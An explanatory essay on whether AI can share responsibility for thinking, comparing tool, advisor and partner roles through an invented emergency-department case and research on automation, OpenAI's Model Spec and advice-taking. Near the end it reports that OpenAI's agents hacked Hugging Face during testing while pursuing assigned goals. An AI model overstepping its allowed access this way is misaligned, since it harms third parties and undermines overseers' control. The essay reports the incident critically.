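# AI as Tool, Advisor or Partner: Whether Machines Can Share Responsibility for Thinking

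## What it means for a machine to share the thinking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in work that people used to do in their heads or with one another, such as diagnosing patients or choosing between plans. Many of them are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. People can relate to such a system in several ways. On the tool model, the user sets the goal, directs the steps and checks the output, and the machine executes. On the advisor model, the machine recommends and the human decides. On the partner model, the machine keeps track of the user's goals and beliefs and takes initiative in the joint work by asking, objecting and checking. In a fourth use, the user treats the system as an answer machine, typing a question and accepting whatever comes back. Few would defend this use as an ideal, but it is easy to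 fall into.

Whether a machine can share responsibility for thinking depends on which role it has (tool, advisor or partner) and on what "responsibility" means.

### One patient, four consultations

In an invented case, a 54-year-old man comes to an emergency department late in the evening with a pressing chest pain that has since gone, and he wants to go home. His electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) looks normal, and so does a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. But the nurse wrote in her notes that she drew the blood barely an hour after the pain began, and troponin can take several hours to rise. She also noted that he got off a long flight two days ago and has a sore calf, which should prompt someone to consider a clot in the lung. The doctor, who has eleven other patients and an AI system at hand, must decide whether the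 man can go home.

With an answer machine, she types in his age and the two normal results and asks whether she can discharge him. It returns a fluent paragraph concluding that discharge is reasonable, and she discharges him.

When she uses the system as a tool, she has already decided that she needs to know the risk of a heart attack. She has the system fetch his old traces, display them beside the new one and calculate a standard risk score from the numbers she supplies. She reads the score, may or may not notice the time of the blood test, and makes her decision.

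As an advisor, the system reviews the record and recommends discharge with a follow-up visit within the week, giving its reasons and an estimate of the risk. She compares this with her own impression of the man and accepts or overrules the recommendation.

Before offering any verdict, a machine acting as a partner asks when the pain began, because the test may have been done too early. It points out that she asked about his heart but has to decide whether he will be safe at home, and that the flight and the calf are relevant to that. When she replies that he looks well, it objects that some people with clots do too. She may find this useful or, at one in the morning, maddening, but the decision is still hers.

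The telling flatters the partner, of course. One could as easily write it so that the machine raises six idle worries and a healthy man spends the night on a trolley, or so that the advisor catches the clot. The case fixes what the words mean and is no evidence about which arrangement works best. The differences are easier to see step by step:

| Step | Answer machine | Tool | Advisor | Partner |
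|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Doctor, in one typed line | Doctor | Doctor, or the designers who chose what the system predicts | Both; the machine may propose a different question |
| Gathering facts | Machine uses whatever the doctor typed | Doctor chooses, machine fetches | Machine goes through the record, doctor adds what she sees | Both; the machine asks for what is missing |
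| Generating options | Machine | Doctor | Machine, then doctor | Both |
| Checking | Nobody | Doctor | Doctor | Each checks the other |
| Deciding | Doctor in form, machine in effect | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor, after hearing objections |
| Answering for the outcome | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor; whether the machine can share in this is in dispute |

Nearly all the variation is in the first four rows. A hospital that tells patients a human always makes the final decision has told them almost nothing about how that human will reach it. The columns describe ways of working rather than products, so the same doctor may use the same system in all four ways in a single day.

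### Doing the steps and answering for them

Cognitive responsibility is the duty to see that somebody carries out the steps of thinking, from framing to deciding, and carries them out well. It covers both task responsibility, which is the job of performing or monitoring a given step, and answerability, which means being the one others can properly ask for reasons and hold to account for the result. If the man collapses at home, investigators will want to know who did what and which person has to explain the result.

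People divide task responsibility whenever they divide work. For example, a nurse draws blood and a laboratory analyser has the job of measuring the troponin. The claim that an AI system has taken over part of the checking is similarly ordinary, and may be true or false of a given system on a given occasion. The claim that it shares in answerability is much bolder. An inquiry could question a language model and get articulate replies, but people disagree about whether those replies would amount to giving an account, and whether anything the inquiry did next would count as holding the machine to account.

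One of the two senses can apply without the other in working life as well as in philosophy. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by automation, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The doctor with the answer machine is in a similar position. She is as answerable for the discharge as if she had reasoned her way to it, but the machine did the reasoning, so she can say little to justify it. If the inquiry asks why she did not wait for a second blood test, she has no reason to give, because she never considered one.

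Some writers treat person and machine as one thinker. In *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) argue that a physician who reasons through a diagnosis alone performs a different mental act from one who works through it with an AI system. They say that a tool operates on the objects of thought, while a cognitive partner takes part in the process. They accept that this difference is a matter of degree, and they give four conditions for partnership: the person routinely turns to the AI, builds its output into further reasoning without verifying all of it, trusts it by default much as people trust their own memory, and adapts to it while also shaping what it produces. Once these conditions hold, they argue, asking whether the human or the AI had the thought is as arbitrary as asking which part of the brain had it.

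The conditions fit the answer machine too well. A doctor who consults the system every time and believes what she reads easily meets the first three, and her typed question partly meets the fourth. The conditions measure how much the human relies on the machine, but they do not require the machine to ask or object to anything. Ayodele and colleagues recognise the danger of misplaced trust and add a separate skill, which they call orchestration, to manage it. Even so, this inquiry most needs an answer to the question they find arbitrary.

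The matter is also unsettled for teams made up only of people. *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* (Palermos, 2022) describes the question of whether a group can count as a single thinking system as among the most interesting and controversial topics in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Every member of a human team can at least explain herself and take the consequences. Adding a machine to the team raises the further worry of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems properly responsible.

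### Where the idea came from

People proposed thinking together with computers long before computers could do their share. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) began with a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For instance, he spent hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one and hoped that he was not typical.

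Licklider's account of symbiosis has elements of both the tool and partner columns of the table. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between, as tools. But he expressly contrasted symbiosis with older machinery that merely extended the human arm or eye. Computers of his day could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated, and he wanted them to help with the formulating too. Through a kind of trial and error, the computer would turn up flaws in the reasoning, so that one could think with it as one does with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. He never quite reconciled these two roles, though he allowed for change by saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also expected the partnership to be temporary, with machines eventually doing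 most of the thinking alone, and guessed that it might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

The human half of Licklider's list has hardly changed since. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes beyond partnership and argues for treating AI as part of the user's own self, but it still reserves goal-setting, value judgments and the reading of context for people. The machine's half has changed a good deal, since the paper assigns it large-scale pattern recognition, in which Licklider expected computers to play a clearly secondary role. Diagnosing chest pain is largely pattern recognition, so the doctor's machine can now do the part that he left mostly to her.

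In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart aimed to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect wonders whether glare from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The calculation is impressive, but the clerk is purely a tool here because the architect had to think of glare, whereas a partner in the sense used here would have raised the subject itself.

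Engelbart also divided mental work into processes that run entirely within the person, processes that run entirely within the artifact, and composite processes that draw on both. Writing a memo, for example, takes planning, composing, copying and distributing. It also takes what he called an executive capability, the ability to call up the right process at the right moment and supervise it. A person can hand a machine everything except this executive capability and still be the one thinking the memo through. The partner model proposes handing over some of the executive capability as well.

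Educational researchers then asked what remains in the person afterwards. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while somebody works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which appear later, when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who may play more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, or may come to keep better time without it. For the doctor, the effect with the system is tonight's decision, and the effect of it is how she handles a patient with chest pain next year when the network is down. The system can improve one of these while making the other worse.

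Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's mindful engagement in the partnership. That still sounds right for the later effect. It may be outdated for the immediate one, because a modern system can return a decent answer to a user who is barely paying attention, so a good immediate result is poor evidence that the user was thinking.

Marlene Scardamalia studies how school classes build knowledge together. In *Can schools enter a Knowledge Society?*, Scardamalia (2000) wrote that it is relatively easy to turn over responsibility for tasks and projects to pupils, but hard to turn over the executive processes, such as setting goals and identifying problems worth pursuing, which teachers typically keep for themselves. By 2002 she was calling the larger aim "collective cognitive responsibility". *Designs for Collective Cognitive Responsibility in Knowledge-Building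 Communities* (Zhang, 2009) reports on a teacher who tried, over three school years, to have his fourth-graders take on increasing collective responsibility for advancing their knowledge of optics. Software supported the work, but the responsibility was to pass from the teacher to the children. Applying the phrase to a language model stretches it, because it puts the machine in the role the children had.

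### Why one scale of autonomy is not enough

Engineers have classified human-machine arrangements by how much the machine does on its own. The best-known scheme, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the human makes every decision. At the next, the computer helps list the options, and above that it also suggests one. In the middle, it carries out its choice if the human approves, and one level higher it acts unless the human stops it in time. At the top, it decides whether to act and whether to tell the human.

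On that scale, the advisor in the chest-pain consultation sits at the third or fourth level, because it recommends a course of action that the doctor is free to refuse. The partner leaves her just as free, and sits at the same level or even lower, since it may ask a question where the advisor would have made a recommendation. The answer machine is also level with the advisor, because the doctor could refuse its answer, though she never does. Three quite different ways of thinking therefore get about the same score. The scale ranks the authority to choose and act, which was the pressing concern for a mechanical arm on the sea bed, but it leaves out who framed the question and who looked for the missing fact. Scoring each step separately would help, but the score for checking would still have to show who checks whom as well as how much, because the doctor checks the advisor, whereas she and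 the partner check each other.

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, treats initiative and authority separately. In his comparison, only humans could initiate action with older computing systems, while either side can with AI, and trust and awareness of the situation run in both directions. Humans keep authority over decisions in both cases. In those terms, the partner is a machine with a good deal of initiative and little authority. Xu also judged that the AI of the time fell short of an effective collaborator, so the partner column may describe an ambition more than a product.

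### Relying too much and too little

A person relies on an AI system when they let its output change or settle what they do. Overreliance means accepting wrong output when one's own judgment or a check would have done better. Underreliance means rejecting correct output. Suppose the doctor accepts the system's low-risk rating, but the man has a clot. If she would have caught it on her own or by reading the nurse's notes, she relied too much. If nothing available that night would have revealed it, she was unlucky. Suppose instead that the system correctly warns of a clot and she dismisses the warning. This underreliance can look like independent thinking, but it does the patient the same harm.

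Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and keeping to one's own answer when it is wrong. This is hard because the doctor has to judge which is the case before she sees the outcome. Overreliance may also reinforce itself. Gutoreva and colleagues point to studies in which people who relied too heavily on automated recommendations became worse at detecting errors and stepping in. If the machine is a partner that raises objections, the doctor may come to take its silence as a sign that all is well, even though it hasn't said so.

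The three models differ on these matters. The advisor model needs a doctor who can tell good advice from bad when she decides; if people cannot do that, her final say protects nobody. The partner model assumes that a machine designed to ask questions will keep her thinking where a finished recommendation would let her stop. Both models are meant to help doctor and machine do better together than she does alone, and the more ambitious versions are meant to beat the machine alone too. The tool model doesn't have to offer as much tonight, and its defenders can claim an advantage over the years, since a doctor who keeps framing and checking for herself gets the practice. The tool and advisor models leave her fully answerable for the decision. Answerability is harder to settle under the partner model, because the machine might press a mistaken objection until she gives way.

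## The case for AI as a tool under the user's command

People who want AI to remain a tool can still accept a machine that beats them at most steps of a task, as a surveyor accepts a laser that measures better than his eye. They want the user to be able to understand what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and stop or redirect it. They also want people to take the credit when the work goes well and the blame when it goes badly. These demands support each other, since it is hard to blame a doctor for something she could neither foresee nor prevent.

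### Shneiderman against the agents

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman turned this attitude into rules for building software. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), he set out what an interface needs for users to feel that they are handling their work themselves. It must keep the objects of interest constantly in view and let users act on them by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Each operation must be quick, small and reversible, and its effect must show immediately. FilmFinder, a prototype from his laboratory at the University of Maryland, displayed films as dots on a chart of year against popularity. Dots vanished or reappeared as the user moved a slider for running time. Users could reverse a change by moving the slider back, and they didn't have to write a query or trust a recommendation.

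In 1997 he defended this approach in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, published as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Maes built software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act for that person without waiting for a command. She argued that computing had become too vast and changeable, and its users too inexpert, for people to do everything by hand. She added that people didn't want to do some jobs themselves. She said she would want someone else to repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

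Shneiderman worried that a program which adapts by itself is hard to predict, and that users who cannot predict a system will not feel responsible for what they do with it. He and Maes disagreed less than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes agreed that users had to understand their agents and be able to take back control, and Shneiderman had little objection to clever automation beneath a predictable interface. Maes has been proved right about the volume of work, since hardly anyone now wants to sort spam by hand, even with good sliders.

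Shneiderman later made more room for automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objected to one-dimensional scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, on which more automation means less human control, and used separate axes for the two. A piano has a lot of human control and almost no automation, while an airbag is the reverse because it has to fire faster than anyone could decide. He wanted designers to aim for plenty of both, as in a digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer picks the subject, sees a preview and can override the settings. His example of automation without enough control was the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about the software.

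The camera example makes the case look easier than it is, because the camera and the photographer control different things. Few people mind letting the camera set the shutter speed if they get the picture they want. Reasoning cannot always be divided this way. If a system weighs the evidence about a patient, the doctor cannot fully control the weighing unless she repeats it herself. Someone still has to decide which steps of thinking can be automated safely, because the two axes of human control and automation do not determine this.

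### Blame, care and the human-sounding machine

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), another computer scientist, Joanna Bryson, made the bluntest argument for keeping blame with people. By "slave" she meant a servant that somebody owns, and she thought ownership acceptable because a robot is not a person. She later conceded that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. She argued that people determine what a robot does, whether they write its goals directly, specify its intelligence, or specify how it will acquire its intelligence. A maker or owner who presents the robot as a person therefore encourages others to blame the wrong party.

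She also thought that people would misdirect their care. They have limited time and sympathy, and whatever they give to a machine is lost to someone who could benefit from it. In her view, designers should avoid building anything that people would owe such care.

Bryson's argument is hardest to apply to systems that learn, because the people who specify how a system learns may not foresee what it will learn. Still, they chose to build and release something unpredictable, and in her view that choice is enough to keep them responsible. Some philosophers go further and hold that a machine can never be more than a tool for human purposes, but Bryson's practical advice does not depend on that claim.

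Chatbots have made her concern more pressing because they can hold a conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review why people attribute human qualities to such systems. Until recently, only people could sustain a varied and relevant conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. It no longer is, because language models produce it too, but people still tend to infer a mind from it. The review calls this habit "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Even users who know they are talking to a computer may respond as if it had a human-like mind. Better models could make the problem worse, because they make fewer of the mistakes that remind users they are talking to a computer.

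Some experimental evidence supports the claim that giving a machine human features raises people's trust in it. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than those with a comparable car that lacked them. This does not prove that their trust was inflated, meaning greater than the car's driving deserved. But the name and voice were not evidence of how well the car drove, so any trust they added was for the wrong reason.

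Shneiderman's remedy is to change the interface. Debating Michael Muller in *On AI Anthropomorphism* (2023), he objected to chatbots that call themselves "I". If Freire and colleagues are right that knowing a chatbot is a computer may not help, telling users that it is a tool is unlikely to be enough.

### What OpenAI means by a tool

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025) and accordingly ranks who can give it orders. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by rules that the company can adjust for particular products. Next come the instructions of developers, who build their own products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines come last and can be overridden by context alone, so a user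 who asks for a realistic pirate gets swearing without having to request it. The model may pursue only the goals that follow from these rules, instructions and guidelines. OpenAI forbids it to seek revenue for the company, preserve itself or act as an enforcer of law or morality.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own account. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which orders to obey by their view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a great many people. It also defends the models' default settings on grounds similar to Shneiderman's, because they let people anticipate what a model will do and change it by asking.

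The user's command has limits, however. In one of OpenAI's examples, a ninth-grader tells an AI maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem for him. OpenAI wants the model to offer another hint, because the developer set up the tutor to withhold solutions. The pupil is probably better off, but the developer's instructions override his.

Other clauses ask for behaviour that people don't usually expect of a tool. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may "politely push back" on a request that goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. If an instruction looks like a mistake, the assistant should also ask for confirmation before taking costly actions. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks for honesty and objectivity and warns against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Users can switch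 off some of this behaviour, but only by explicit instruction.

OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. Its *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and a larger one followed on 29 October 2026. The new edition, published with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new edition also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

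OpenAI now wants GPT to consider how users might see a request after learning something relevant or thinking for longer. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's example of an angry email that the sender may regret. GPT can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who once asked for help in not ordering sweets on impulse. If he then asks for a chocolate fondant, GPT should check once and place the order if he confirms. It should not check if he wants cupcakes for his child's class.

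A system that remembers what someone wanted last month and mentions it at the right moment does much of what defines a partner. This resembles what the researcher Eric Horvitz called mixed initiative. GPT remains a tool only in that the user still decides, even if GPT objects. Mowshowitz finds the new edition's philosophy close to that of the old one. He notes that it still consists of rules of action, whereas the constitution that OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote for its models puts more weight on character. These are all intentions, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully live up to them.

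### The chest-pain patient again

The doctor in the emergency department has decided that the danger to rule out is a heart attack, and she asks her system for a risk score. The HEART score, a common one, gives zero to two points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. The patient is 54, which adds one point, and his normal electrocardiogram and troponin add none. If she rates his history as moderately suspicious and he smokes, the total is three, which counts as low risk. The total is correct, but the score does not account for when the nurse drew the blood, or for the patient's flight and sore calf.

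A better tool could help her without offering an opinion. In the 1990s, Shneiderman's laboratory built LifeLines, which draws a personal history, such as a medical record, along a time axis. On such a display, the troponin test would appear barely an hour after the start of the pain, and she might well notice how short the interval was. The hospital could also add a fixed rule that flags any troponin sample taken within three hours of the first symptoms. Once she learned this rule, she would know exactly what the absence of a flag meant, whereas she could infer much less if an AI partner raised no concern.

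The clot is a harder case. The hospital may well have a score for clots too, but on the tool model she has to ask for it, and she will ask only if the flight and the calf have made her think of a clot. If they have, the tool model works very well, because she orders the right tests and can explain every step to an inquiry. If they haven't, an inquiry can easily see that the omission was hers, but that doesn't help the patient.

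### Where command becomes difficult

Many users are in her position, because giving a command requires knowing what to ask for. Defenders of tools reply that people can find out what they want by trying things. FilmFinder's users didn't have to know in advance which film they wanted. They moved the sliders, looked at the results, and changed their minds freely. This is a good answer when a designer can put all the options on the screen, but a poor one when the user's problem is a possibility that nobody has put there, such as the clot, or the glare that Engelbart's architect had to think of for himself.

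OpenAI lets the model fill gaps in a user's request with assumptions, as long as the user can see and correct them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user comparing job offers, in which the model may apply a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. This keeps the user in command of the assumption, even though the model introduced it.

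The tool model is harder to apply when the user cannot check the output. Read strictly, it requires the user to inspect what the machine produces, but a person who asks for a translation into a language she cannot read has no way to do so. Defenders of the model can fairly answer that people have always used instruments they could not check. The doctor doesn't verify the troponin analyser either. She relies on the laboratory that calibrates it and the regulator that approved it. Shneiderman likewise wants sound engineering, a safety culture within organisations and independent oversight.

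The comparison holds for an instrument that makes one kind of measurement with a known error. A language model answers all kinds of questions, and a user who has seen it get ten right may have little idea whether the eleventh is a kind it gets wrong. This makes the model harder to predict, and Shneiderman's whole case depends on prediction. A designer can make the system somewhat more predictable by narrowing its job, for example by having it display the lines of the record that support each statement. The doctor can check those lines in seconds, though they will not show her what the system left out.

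Agents that work for hours are the hardest case, because direct manipulation depends on small steps with visible effects, and an agent may take hundreds of steps while its user is asleep. Asking for approval at each step would not solve this. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that constant requests could train users to confirm everything automatically, which would make their approval meaningless.

The company's alternative was an agreed scope that sets what the agent may do, what it may spend or alter, and when it must stop and ask. In its example of a London business trip, the agent proposes a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. It must not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and vague orders do not widen the limits. Clubic reports another example from the new edition, in which a user tells GPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee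 cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but GPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for this kind of system, which acts with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. They do not attribute human-like intentions or moral responsibility to it. The term is defensible, but Shneiderman's user commanded each step, whereas the user of an agentic tool sets the limits of the work and depends on the agent to respect them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents the incident as an example of how advanced models can break rules while pursuing assigned goals. Three months later, OpenAI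 moved its rule on controlling side effects from the fixed top level to one that users can override, a change Mowshowitz notes with regret. Users now have more command over the tool but less protection against their own careless orders.

A defender of the tool model can reasonably say, up to a point, that the incident supports tighter control. Shneiderman had already recommended audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), and in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he favoured control centres from which people supervise automated systems. A hospital or an airline can pay staff to monitor the systems and read the logs. Someone who leaves an agent to rearrange her business overnight has no control room, and in the morning she may find a record of several hundred actions that would take longer to read than the job would have taken her to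 do.

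## The case for AI as an advisor to a human who decides

Hospitals, courts and banks used statistical scores as advice for decades before anyone could converse with a machine. An emergency doctor looks at a risk score before admitting or discharging a patient. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A loan officer sees the estimated chance that an applicant will default, although banks now let software decide many small loans without human review.

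### Advice without authority

This arrangement is popular partly because it is easy to adopt. The machine adds information that no single professional has, such as patterns in thousands of past cases, and the information is often good. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. The professional still makes the decision, so a hospital does not have to change who may discharge a patient. If the system turns out to be bad, the hospital can switch it off and still have somebody to decide.

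An institution also has a better reason, which is that a forecast does not settle a decision. A judge who learns that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing his court date still has to decide whether that justifies locking him up. A machine can forecast better than the judge and still have no authority to make that decision. On the advisor model, the machine forecasts and the person with authority weighs what is at stake. These roles overlap when the machine recommends discharge, because that recommendation, unlike a percentage, already contains a threshold that somebody chose.

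Leaving the decision to one named person also makes it clear who is accountable. The patient's family, the defendant and the refused applicant all know whom to ask. That person can explain the decision, correct it, and lose their licence if they were reckless. Knowing this beforehand gives them a motive to take care over the particular case, while the software company has only a general motive to be careful. If a hospital spread the decision over the doctor, the company and whoever supplied the data, each could blame the others. The argument assumes that somebody must be answerable, and that people take answerability less seriously when they hold a small share of it. It doesn't depend on whether machines have minds.

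The obvious objection is that a signature shows who made a decision but not whether she had grounds for it. If she cannot assess the advice, blaming her is rather like blaming the last person to handle a parcel for its contents. The accountability argument therefore depends on how people use advice, which psychologists have studied at length.

### How far advice moves people

Their standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is simply the person who decides. A participant first makes an estimate alone, for example of a man's weight from his photograph. The experimenter then shows her an advisor's estimate. Finally she gives a second estimate, which she may revise or leave alone, and often she earns money for accuracy. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

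weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose she starts at 40, the advisor says 60, and she ends at 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between them, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The formula gives no result if the advisor's estimate is the same as her first one. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a weight of 0.75 moves her closer to the right answer if that is 58 but further from it if it is 41. Nor does it work for yes-or-no questions, where there is no distance between estimates to divide. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which AI systems advised people on yes-or-no predictions, instead compared each participant's answer and confidence before and after the advice.

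How far she should move toward the advice depends partly on how accurate the advisor is compared with her. Suppose that each has an error variance (average squared error) of σ², that neither tends to err in one direction, and that their errors are independent. A final estimate that puts weight *w* on the advice then has a variance of [(1 − *w*)² + *w*²]σ². This is smallest at *w* = 0.5, where it is half the variance of either estimate alone. The best weight is higher for a more accurate advisor. For example, it is 0.8 if the advisor's error variance is a quarter of hers.

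Most people move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 37 per cent of the way towards the advice when the experimenters described the advisor in neutral terms, 48 per cent when the description suggested high quality and 32 per cent when it suggested low quality. Such discounting adds little error when the person and the advisor are equally accurate, since a weight of 0.3 on the advice gives a variance of 0.58σ², compared with the minimum of 0.5σ². It adds much more with the superior advisor just described, where the same weight gives a variance of about 0.51σ², compared with 0.20σ² at the best weight.

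People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the reasons for the advisor's. They may also give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everybody moving three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it and seven ignoring it. People do often choose one estimate or the other instead of blending them.

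People also judge the advisor, inferring expertise from its track record, experience or even confidence, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Confidence is a poor guide to a language model's expertise, because the model can produce a confident sentence as easily as a hesitant one. A track record is better, but someone has to check how earlier advice turned out. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung hypothesize that people without such feedback trust an advisor more when it agrees with them on matters they already feel sure about. This works tolerably well for people who are usually right when they feel sure, but it would also reward an advisor for flattering them.

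### Aversion and appreciation

Two groups of researchers appeared to reach opposite conclusions about machine advisors.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which people could bet on a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first, 361 people at the Wharton School's laboratory acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the results, another made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result. The model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

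People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among those who had not seen it, while seeing their own mistakes barely lowered their confidence in themselves. They avoided the model even though, across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw it do better. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion. They found it again when 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the humans made nearly twice as much error as the model.

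Expectations may explain part of this. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the airline study expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two, yet they were more forgiving of their own errors. Participants in these studies also tended to think that people learn from mistakes and improve with practice better than models do, which makes human errors seem more temporary.

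Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor experiment and changed only the label on the advice. In their first study, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. The number was an average of many people's guesses, so both labels were accurate. The gap was similar when participants predicted how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction study, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

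Whether participants had seen the algorithm fail explains much of the conflict. Those in Logg's experiments had not. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model at work either preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past performance, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. So people often favour an algorithm at first, though less when the alternative is their own judgement, and turn against it after seeing it make mistakes.

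Whether people favour AI also depends on the task. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu explains that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. The paper he co-wrote, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Forecasting product sales meets both conditions, but a man with chest pain may well feel that his case does not. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and the label researchers gave the machine. They suspect that some of the aversion is an artefact of how researchers study it.

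One of Logg's later experiments is more worrying for the advisor model than any of this, because it tested professionals. Seventy people who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public made the same four judgments, three of them forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Three forecasts are weak evidence about expertise, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, so ignoring it was no mistake. Still, hospitals and courts leave the final decision to experienced people, and experience may make them less willing to use advice.

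However, having the final say may be what makes people willing to use a machine at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its output. A doctor who adjusts an algorithm's good forecast will sometimes make it worse, but without that option she might have stopped using the algorithm after its first mistake.

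### When the advisor can talk

The advisors in these experiments mostly gave a number. A language model can also give reasons, answer questions and adapt to the person asking, and people seem to like this. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' advice on everyday well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, and on effectiveness and warmth.

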